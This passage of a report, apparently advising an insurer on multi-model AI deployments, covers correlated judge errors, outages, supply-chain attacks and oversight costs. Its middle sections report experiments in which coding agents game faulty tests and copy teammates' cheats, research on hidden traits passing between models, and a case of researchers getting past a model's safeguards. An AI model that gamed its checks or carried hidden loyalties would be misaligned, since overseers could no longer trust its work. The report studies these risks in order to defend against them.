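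A larger panel doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about as much as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

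The evidence that AI judges favour answers from their own model family is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) corrected for answer quality by comparing how judges from four families rated the same models' answers. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family. Familiarity may explain part of this, since the judges found text from their own family easier to predict. However, the models in that study were all old. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 marked explanations in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), neither consistently favoured its own family. On one measure, Gemini gave GPT's work a higher score than GPT did.

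The best reviewer may also depend on the kind of mistake. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether judges changed their verdicts when a prompt contained misleading cues, such as a suggestion that most people preferred the wrong answer. Audits by a model from the same family corrected only a fraction of the errors. A model from a different family could do better, but no single model was the most resistant to every cue. The insurer should therefore test a fraud reviewer on fraud and a code reviewer on code.

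### Groups that talk themselves into agreement

A second model may stop being independent once it exchanges views with the first. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues had groups of agents score the same work over five rounds and read each other's comments between rounds. In most settings, the spread of their scores fell by half or more. The average score also drifted towards one end of the scale, changing less with each round.

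A useful discussion should produce some convergence, so the effects on the final decisions matter more. In the coding experiment, one agent wrote programs and four others reviewed them for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. Discussion reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among the programs the reviewers considered ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round, and several of these were the same for different models.

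In the hiring experiment, the researchers told one agent to favour stereotyped choices for two rounds. The other agents' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers withdrew the instruction.

Ganesh and colleagues tested mixed groups, using different models to write and review code and giving each hiring evaluator a different model. The same problems persisted, and they found no noticeable benefit from mixing models. But the agents in those groups all saw each other's views, so the result doesn't show that a different model is useless when it reviews alone. It supports the earlier advice to hide the first model's decision until the second has reached its own.

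### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when one agent cheats and others can see it. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the work properly. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could write correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

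Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier work and see whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

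One experiment counts against the need for a different model. Vaid had another copy of GPT-5.6-luna review the submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. A copy can therefore be an excellent reviewer when the model can recognise a violation but commits it anyway. A different model matters more when the first one doesn't recognise the problem.

But catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. The insurer should probably hide rejected work from other agents, although Vaid hasn't yet tested whether that helps.

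Vaid's live teams and networks all used a single model, so the experiments can't show whether a mixed team would cheat less. But models differed greatly in how readily they copied a cheat. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An agent that reports faulty tests might also keep some teammates from cheating. A warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, but 82% cheated despite the warning when it did.

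Cheating can pass between model families. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained a small Qwen model until it often cheated, then gave ten examples of its code to other models. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in about 25% of cases. Knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to how it will behave, since one Claude model copied more than any other here and a later one never copied in Vaid's tests.

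Separate reviewers blocked most of the cheats in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the automated test, so the insurer's reviewer should not see whether earlier checks approved an action.

These experiments also suggest a risk in shared logs. Agents copied cheats by reading each other's work, so the common log that helps staff compare agents could also spread misbehaviour among them. The insurer can still use the log to compare agents if it lets them add entries but not read other agents' entries.

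### What models inherit from each other

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes names the cat when asked about its favourite animal.

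The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student are the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on that Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

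One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that a trait slightly shifts a model's internal numbers in a direction partly specific to that model, which leaves faint patterns in whatever the model writes. A student model with the same internal layout, trained on that text, can reproduce the patterns by shifting its own numbers in the same direction, and so acquires the trait. A different model picks up less of the trait from the same text.

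Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it when they adjusted a whole model. They used small models and varied what the teacher and student had in common. When the two were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any student in a comparison group did. When the two had different designs, 14% did, and the typical increase was much smaller. Common ancestry therefore makes inheritance much more likely but isn't necessary. Ordinary text may also carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

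Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and none tested an invoice reviewer. But if a hidden loyalty or a habit of overlooking certain invoices passed between models in the same way, removing suspicious examples from the training data might not stop it. A reviewer built on the same base model as the claims agent would be most at risk of picking it up.

The insurer could create such a link by accident if, to save money, it built the reviewer by training a small model on thousands of the claims agent's past decisions. The reviewer would learn the agent's visible mistakes and perhaps some tendencies that nobody could see in the data. Training a different base model on decisions that people made themselves would cost more, but it would avoid both problems unless those people had relied on the claims agent's advice.

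## What happens when a supplier is cut off, fails or is compromised

A second model can also keep work going when the first is unavailable. Three events in 2026 show how far an organisation can rely on this backup. In March, attackers put credential-stealing code into software that companies use to access models from many suppliers. In June, a US government order took two Claude models offline for nearly three weeks. In September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning.

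### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

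The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the merits of the order mattered less to its customers than the lack of warning, since they could not have predicted from their own use of Fable 5 that it would become unavailable that evening.

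Security teams had perhaps the most to lose, because many were using Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban.

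On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and was due to return later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Buying the same model through a second cloud would therefore have given a customer no protection.

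When Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) noted. Companies whose applications already worked on Opus 4.8 could keep running them. Most customers were probably in that position, since Fable 5 was only three days old. The suspension would have been much harder to handle if they had spent a year fitting prompts and tools to the model.

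Reporters mostly described who had lost access, so there is little evidence of how well customers' fallbacks worked. Opus 4.8 also had problems that week. Anthropic's *Opus 4.8 errors* (2026) records about 12 minutes of errors on 16 June, and two reports titled *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) cover a 42-minute incident that night and another the next morning. Anthropic gave no cause, so nobody outside the company can tell whether displaced Fable users overloaded the model. According to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces (2026), the older models Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 stopped accepting requests on 15 June, with no automatic switch to another model, so a fallback plan that named either would have failed three days after the suspension began.

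The research firm Gartner advised affected customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to a weaker model. It told them to choose an approved alternative for each kind of work, and to pause any work for which lower quality or different safety behaviour would be unacceptable. For the insurer, an older model would probably be good enough for call summaries, but staff would want to test it before using it to estimate large repair costs.

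A second supplier would have helped with this order, but the same government can restrict several suppliers. The broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Roughly 20 organisations were included in that first release, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). For a few days in late June, a company that wanted the latest model from either developer needed Washington's permission. An open model on the company's own computers would be harder to cut off, because no supplier could switch it off remotely. But it might be weaker, and a government could still forbid its use.

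When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the filter blocks. An insurer returning its software team to Fable 5 would therefore need to test the new version, including the cases where Opus 4.8 answers instead.

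The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic is still unfinished after more than six months, which is some evidence of how long a planned replacement takes, though not of what it costs. The department apparently kept using Claude during the move, so it might have switched faster in an emergency, and military systems may need approvals that an insurer's do not. Still, the move has taken far longer than the overnight switch that the Fable order required.

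### The outages of 3 September

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had problems at the same time. The table combines times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and a copy of Anthropic's incident record in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

| Service | Problems began (UTC) | Problems ended (UTC) | Supplier's explanation |
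|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:25 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected at once for 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's problems, so the total seems to include the time between ChatGPT's first fix and its later errors. ChatGPT's first period of errors lasted only 34 minutes. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

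Nobody has shown that the three outages had a common cause. One is most plausible for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. ITPro reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. But Anthropic also uses several other companies' infrastructure, and it did not say where its fault was. Some people on X suggested that users switching from Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed its own routing error.

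Outages of one service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail together. As a rough estimate, if each service had 50 two-hour outages a year at random times, all three would be down together by chance about once in 50 years. But if one fault took down Claude and Grok for three hours, there would be about a 3% chance of an unrelated ChatGPT outage overlapping with it. Real outages may also cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, so coincidences are probably more likely than these estimates suggest. A shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that a shared cloud failure caused all three.

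A second supplier would still have been useful that morning. A company that switched from Claude to ChatGPT as soon as Claude failed would have had more than an hour of use before OpenAI's routing error began, and that error shut out only some users. OpenAI's incident record lists ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex but not the API, through which companies' own software calls OpenAI's models, so automated workflows may have kept running. Anthropic's API did have errors. Anthropic's record lists Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so a company that kept Opus 5 as a backup for Fable 5.1 would have had both fail at once.

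On 23 July, ChatGPT, Codex and the API all had errors because network maintenance went wrong at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers. The provider's automatic defence against floods of traffic then caused a second wave of disruption, and restoring everything took almost seven hours (OpenAI, 2026). The insurer's second AI supplier might have failed too if it had used the same provider in the same region. This risk is why the Zurich study recommends that companies look beyond their direct suppliers.

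### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program call more than 100 model interfaces, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, in a single format. Many companies use it as their gateway, so it may have access to the keys for every model supplier they use.

The attackers reached LiteLLM by first compromising Trivy, a security tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build system always fetched the latest version of Trivy, so it ran the compromised one. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes two mistakes that made this worse: every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. The scanner could therefore read credentials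 it didn't need.

On 24 March 2026, the attackers used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages. These versions searched each affected computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the affected computers.

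LiteLLM said the false versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time fits the download count better. Programmers and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. At that rate, there would be at most 80,000 downloads of all versions together in 40 minutes. There were fewer victims than downloads, since one company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

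Using several models did not protect a company, because the malware did not need to fool any of them. Having more suppliers could also increase the harm. If the insurer's gateway held keys for four suppliers, the attackers could steal all four, and staff would have to replace them all before they could trust any route through the gateway. A company that used one model through its supplier's own library would have had no reason to install LiteLLM.

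But connecting directly to a supplier has similar risks. In May, attackers put malicious code into the official Python library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sent requests to Mistral without using that library. If the insurer removed its gateway, it would replace one dependency with another, and if it kept its four suppliers, it might have four libraries to monitor.

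Most customers who escaped the LiteLLM attack had controlled when their software changed. LiteLLM's official packaged gateway used fixed versions of its components, so the malicious releases never reached it. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. It recommends specifying an exact version of each package and checking the file against a stored fingerprint, or waiting perhaps three days before installing anything new. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions, but it would delay urgent security repairs unless staff made an exception. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM before PyPI quarantined it, and if everyone waited, fewer early users would notice an attack.

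### What makes a fallback real

Each of these events would have defeated some fallbacks and left others working.

| Event | Older model, same supplier | Second supplier, same gateway | Second supplier, separate route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government suspends one model | Works | Works | Works |
| Supplier's whole service fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Attackers steal the gateway's keys | Unsafe until staff replace the keys | Unsafe until staff replace the keys | Works if the gateway never held its key |
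| Several suppliers fail together | Probably fails | May fail | May fail |

A fallback model works only if engineers have prepared it. They need to have tested the prompts and tools on it, which can take weeks, according to VentureBeat's survey of model swaps. They also need to confirm that it can open the right records and return answers in the format the claims software expects.

A fallback that works in a test under light load may fail for lack of capacity when everyone switches at once. Suppose three suppliers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each remaining supplier would need 105% of its capacity. If only a fifth of those customers could switch, the remaining suppliers would reach 77%, so a prepared customer's fallback may work partly because most other customers don't have one.

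OpenAI has reported small versions of this problem in its own systems. In one outage, a configuration change sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and overloaded it for about 40 minutes. In another, a regional database copy became unavailable and the remaining copies could not carry the full load. A customer can ask its second supplier to reserve capacity, and should at least know the limits on its account there. It can also decide in advance which work to prioritize.

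A fallback that works technically may still be unusable if its terms have not been approved. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of the model over data retention before the government order, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*. If the insurer's lawyers have not agreed to a second supplier's terms, its claims staff can't lawfully or safely send medical reports to that supplier during an outage.

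### A drill for the insurer

Ticong proposes removing the main model from a workflow for a while and seeing whether employees can finish the same task. They should not have to request new access, rebuild prompts or wait for engineers. For the insurer's claim forms, the drill could go like this:

1. A manager chooses an ordinary working day and doesn't tell the claims team or its engineers which one. The manager can stop the drill at any time.
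2. Staff cancel the main model's key for a test copy of the workflow, so that nothing can quietly fall back on the main model.
3. The test copy receives a full day's forms, while the real workflow continues as usual.
4. Among the forms are 200 old ones with known answers, so that staff can compare the two models' mistakes.
5. At the end of the day, staff restore the main model and check that no claim has disappeared or gone through twice.

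Any emergency request for permission, money or a new prompt counts as a failure, even if an engineer deals with it in ten minutes, because during a real outage the same engineer might be handling twelve workflows.

Running the drill at a full day's volume tests whether the spare account has enough capacity. If the department reads 150 forms an hour and the spare account allows only 50, a test with ten forms would pass, but the full drill would leave 100 forms unread every hour and 800 after an eight-hour day. The 200 forms with known answers test the spare's accuracy. If the main model misreads 4 of them and the spare misreads 14, the spare would make about 84 mistakes in a day of 1,200 forms, compared with 24 for the main model. The insurer might accept that for a day but not for the nearly three weeks of the Fable suspension.

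Once the claims team passes, the insurer can repeat the drill with the gateway switched off to check whether the separate route works without it. It should also try a morning with no AI, because staff may no longer know where the paper forms are. It should repeat both drills regularly, since suppliers change and retire models. For example, a company that passed in May with Opus 4 as its spare could have had no fallback by the afternoon of 15 June.

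## What each added system costs to approve and oversee

A spare model that passes its drill in May could behave differently after its developer updates it in June, so the insurer has to keep retesting the model for as long as it might be needed. Every model in daily use needs the same retesting, so the number of models the insurer can run safely depends partly on how many hours its staff have for testing.

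### What one approval involves

When the claims department asks for a new model to estimate repair costs, staff first review the supplier. They need to know where it will store customers' photos and bank details, how long it will keep them and whether it may train AI on them. Two memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) describe this kind of review in detail for American federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it and tells them to write contracts that permanently bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent.

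Security staff then attack the workflow while it has the same tools and access it will have in use, for example by hiding instructions in a repair invoice. Other staff evaluate the model on the intended task, using past claims with known outcomes. Under OMB's buying memo, independent evaluations must use data the agency has chosen. The data should resemble the real work as closely as possible. The supplier should not have access to the data, because it could then train its model to do well on those cases.

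If the model passes, engineers set its permissions and connect its logs. Managers write an incident plan covering who can switch the model off, how the department will work without it and how to find the decisions it got wrong. OMB calls AI "high-impact" when it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For high-impact AI, someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must also review the assessment. A named person then signs to accept the remaining risk.

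Much of this has to happen again when the model changes. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan to reassess an AI after a significant modification, meaning one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. But the insurer has to rerun at least some of its tests to tell whether an update is significant.

An existing approval can also cover a model that didn't exist when officials granted it. In August 2026, federal agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had government authorisation, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). One of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack a few weeks earlier. Agencies didn't have to review the whole service again, but their tests of older models could not show how the new ones would perform on their work.

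### Work that carries over to the next system

The insurer doesn't have to start from nothing each time. The table separates the work it can reuse from the work it must repeat.

| Step | Do once and reuse | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and data review | Write the questions and standard contract terms | Check each supplier's answers and the data each workflow sends |
| Security testing | Collect attacks and build a safe place to run them | Run the attacks on each model with each workflow's tools |
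| Evaluation on the task | Collect past cases with known answers | Run each model on the cases for its workflows and read its failures |
| Permissions | Set up identities and access rules | Decide what each workflow may reach |
| Logging | Choose a common format and store | Convert each supplier's records and relearn what is normal |
| Incident plan | Decide who is on call and who can stop an agent | Rehearse how each workflow runs without its model |

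Permissions depend mostly on the workflow, so a second model doing the same job can usually have the same access as the first. Evaluation results carry over least, because a model's score on fraud cases is poor evidence of how well it reads contracts, and so is another model's score.

Reusing tests also repeats their mistakes. If the insurer's 200 false invoices include no forged repair photos, every model could pass and still be vulnerable to them. Someone other than the original author should add new cases from time to time.

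### The hours for twelve workflows

To compare the recurring staff time that different arrangements require, suppose every developer updates its model four times a year. For each update, staff spend 150 hours evaluating the model and 20 hours retesting each workflow that uses it. These figures are invented, though OMB's buying memo gives quarterly testing as one example of an interval.

With one model, each update takes 150 + 12 × 20 = 390 hours, so four updates a year take 1,560 hours. With four models that serve three workflows each, an update takes 150 + 3 × 20 = 210 hours, but the sixteen updates a year take 3,360 hours. If staff test two models on all twelve workflows, the eight updates a year take 390 hours each, or 3,120 hours in total.

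The last row of the table applies the same figures to the mixture described earlier, in which the main model serves eleven workflows and the second family serves six.

| Arrangement | Model evaluations a year | Workflow retests a year | Hours a year | Tested fallback models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 4 | 48 | 1,560 | None |
| Four models, three workflows each | 16 | 48 | 3,360 | None |
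| Two models, both tested on everything | 8 | 96 | 3,120 | All twelve workflows |
| The mixture | 8 | 68 | 2,560 | Two workflows, with independent checks in four others |

Fragmentation costs 240 hours more than full redundancy here. It helps to contain failures, but none of the twelve workflows has a substitute.

Four models would take less work than two fully tested ones if retesting a workflow took more than 25 hours, or if evaluating a model took less than 120. A good set of reusable tests might bring evaluation below 120 hours.

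The table also leaves out the initial work of fitting a second model to each workflow, which can take weeks. At two 40-hour weeks for each of the twelve workflows, full redundancy would need another 960 hours in the first year, giving it the most hours of any arrangement that year. The mixture needs less of this work because the second family serves only six workflows.

If the insurer has only the 1,560 hours that one model requires, moving to four models leaves 97.5 hours for each update instead of the 210 it needs. Staff would have to skip more than half the testing, so dividing their attention could raise each system's risk. The insurer could accept fewer updates if its suppliers keep old versions available, but it would wait longer for security improvements. It can save more by removing systems that few people use. OMB recommends deciding in advance what would justify retiring a system,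 such as a change in its cost or performance.

### The work of reading alerts

Reviewing false alarms may take more time than the extra testing. In the earlier example with 10,000 legitimate actions a day, adding a different model with a correlation of 0.5 produced 98 extra false alarms a day. If a person needs three minutes to review each one, the reviews take 4.9 hours a day, or about 1,225 hours over 250 working days. By comparison, the mixture requires 1,000 more hours of testing than a single model.

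The second model adds much less work if it reviews only large payments. With 400 of those a day, it would add about four false alarms a day, which would take roughly 50 hours a year to read.

More staff time may not be enough if agents act too quickly. One failure Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene." An agent that makes ten bad payments a minute could make 30 while someone spends three minutes on the first alert. The insurer needs a rule that holds such payments until someone has dealt with the alert.

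### American federal rules

Both OMB memos still appear to be in force in late 2026, and the OECD added the buying memo to its policy database in July (*OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)*, 2026). The memos don't bind a private insurer, and they exclude national security systems, but they show how a very large organisation has tried to control the cost of approval.

M-25-21 mildly favours using fewer models. It requires agencies to reuse models, code and assessments of AI performance, and calls for streamlined approval where uses are closely related and have similar risks. Agencies can do this more easily if they run the same model for similar jobs. But the memo doesn't limit the number of models, and it requires most of its detailed checks only for high-impact AI. Agencies had until April 2026 to document those checks, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply unless an official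 has granted a waiver.

An agency's workload therefore depends heavily on which uses count as high-impact. By default, the category includes detecting fraud against government services and making hiring decisions. But the government's personnel agency has said that some uses that help evaluate applicants probably fall outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). This reading saves many hours of review, but it means fewer checks on a system that may influence who gets a job.

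The buying memo is mainly about keeping suppliers replaceable, and it favours neither a single model nor a variety of them. It warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" and requires contract terms that reduce lock-in, such as rights to move data and models to another supplier. An agency could meet these terms while using one model for everything, but the right to switch would not give it a tested alternative.

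A later OMB memo adds to the work agencies must do for each supplier. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies must collect documents describing how a model was trained and tested, along with its acceptable-use policy and user guides. An agency with four suppliers would have four sets of documents to read and keep current.

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, reduces the work of approving and overseeing each added system. Its rules bar agencies from demanding extra security information from a certified supplier unless a senior official finds a demonstrable need and notifies the programme (FedRAMP, 2026). These rules took effect in July 2026, and the full set becomes mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

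Even when a service is certified, the agency must still authorise each of its systems that uses the service and review the supplier's guide to secure settings. It should also read the supplier's regular security reports and send an official to quarterly reviews. An agency with four certified AI services would have sixteen of these reviews a year, compared with four for an agency with one. None of this tests whether a model is good at the agency's task.

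Agencies have a growing choice of certified AI products. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported in November that Perplexity had become the first company to complete FedRAMP's faster process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one. ChatGPT had a pilot certification at that level, and nearly 100 products, including one from Anthropic, had begun the process. However, if a service has only the new entry-level certification, agencies should not use it for more than 12 months unless its supplier is seeking a higher one.

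### Europe's rules for financial companies

If the insurer operates in the European Union, it must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial companies' use of information and communications technology (ICT). It must keep a register of all its ICT service contracts, and regulators have drafted standard templates for it (Mondaq). Before signing a new contract, the insurer must investigate the supplier, check for conflicts of interest and consider whether the contract would increase its concentration risk (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*). Each added supplier therefore requires another investigation and more entries in the register.

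For services that support critical or important functions, DORA identifies two warning signs, which Advisera's *Article 29* reproduces. One is a supplier that the company could not easily replace. The other is having several such contracts with the same supplier, or with closely connected ones. Applied to the insurer's arrangements, they give different results:

| Arrangement | Hard-to-replace supplier | Several contracts with one supplier |
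|---|---|---|
| One model for all twelve workflows | Yes | Yes, if the departments have separate contracts |
| Four models, three workflows each | Probably yes, four times | Less likely |
| Two models, both tested on everything | No, if the fallback works | Possible with either supplier |

DORA doesn't forbid any of these arrangements. A company has to weigh the benefits and costs of the alternatives, but it can keep a single supplier if it has good reasons. The rules favour a supplier the company can replace, rather than uniformity or variety for its own sake, so having four untested alternatives is little better than having one.

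Supervisors may push harder for variety than the text suggests. Alexander (2026) reported in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that regulators and chief risk officers saw dependence on a few technology suppliers as an obstacle to resilience. Europe's financial supervisors named external dependencies as a key vulnerability in their autumn 2026 risk update (European Banking Authority, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies*, 2026). But Walker (2026) found in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers caused only about a third of the failures covered by DORA's first annual report. Adding suppliers would do little about failures that begin inside a company.

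DORA also lets European supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Officials in Paris indicated on 2 December that specialist AI developers were likely to come under this supervision too, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Supervisors might then find problems that a single customer could not. However, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the regulators would have over the American cloud companies already on their list.

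### What official records measure

The OMB memos set deadlines but don't estimate how many staff hours an approval takes. M-25-21 does require each high-impact assessment to include a summary of costs and expected savings. If agencies published these summaries in a common format, other organisations could replace invented figures like the 150 and 20 hours above with real ones. For now, the insurer's best source is its own timesheets, provided they record work on each model separately from work on each workflow.

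FedRAMP has published little evidence on how much work agencies save by reusing authorisations. In a blog post that Will quotes, it says agencies already use its pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacks the data to demonstrate this properly. In July 2026 it stopped publishing how often agencies reuse authorisations. More than 17 months passed between the announcement of FedRAMP's faster process and the first entry-level certification, but that was the time needed to set up the process, not to certify one product.

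Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. These inventories are better evidence than a software company's survey because agencies have to list particular uses. But they don't show how many systems an agency runs. The insurer's inventory would have twelve entries whether it ran one model or twelve, so a reader would also need to know the model, supplier and cloud behind each entry to count the systems.

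### Whether one mandatory tool drives staff to others

An inventory also misses the tools employees use without permission. Advocates of choice argue that if the insurer imposes one tool, employees who find that it works poorly for them will paste claims into personal accounts on other services. The insurer would then have several separate systems that nobody had approved, with no logs and no contract to protect customers' data.

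The argument is plausible, but approving many tools could have the same effect. If testers are busy with sixteen model updates a year, new requests take longer to review, and employees may not wait for approval. The effect may depend on whether people have a tool that works for their task and a quick way to request another, rather than on how many tools are approved. The OMB memos and the FedRAMP and DORA rules include no measurements that would settle this.

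The insurer could test whether a second approved tool reduces the use of unapproved AI services. It could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then use network records to compare the share of employees in each half who visit unapproved services. If the second tool cut that share from 10% to 5%, the insurer would need about 435 employees in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if colleagues copy each other's habits. Network records would miss people who use their own phones, so an anonymous survey would help. The insurer should also record how long each team waits for approvals, because a long wait could explain the result.

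Suppliers can bring in unapproved AI too. A garage might use a chatbot to write the repair estimate that the insurer's claims model then reads. OMB tells agencies to consider whether a contract should require suppliers to disclose such use.

The governance memo suggests a middle course between banning a model that employees request and fully approving it. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum checks for high-impact AI if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks it centrally. The insurer could likewise let ten claims handlers try a new model for a month on old claims with the names removed. The handlers would get a quick answer to their request, and the insurer would learn whether the model was worth the hours a full approval would take.
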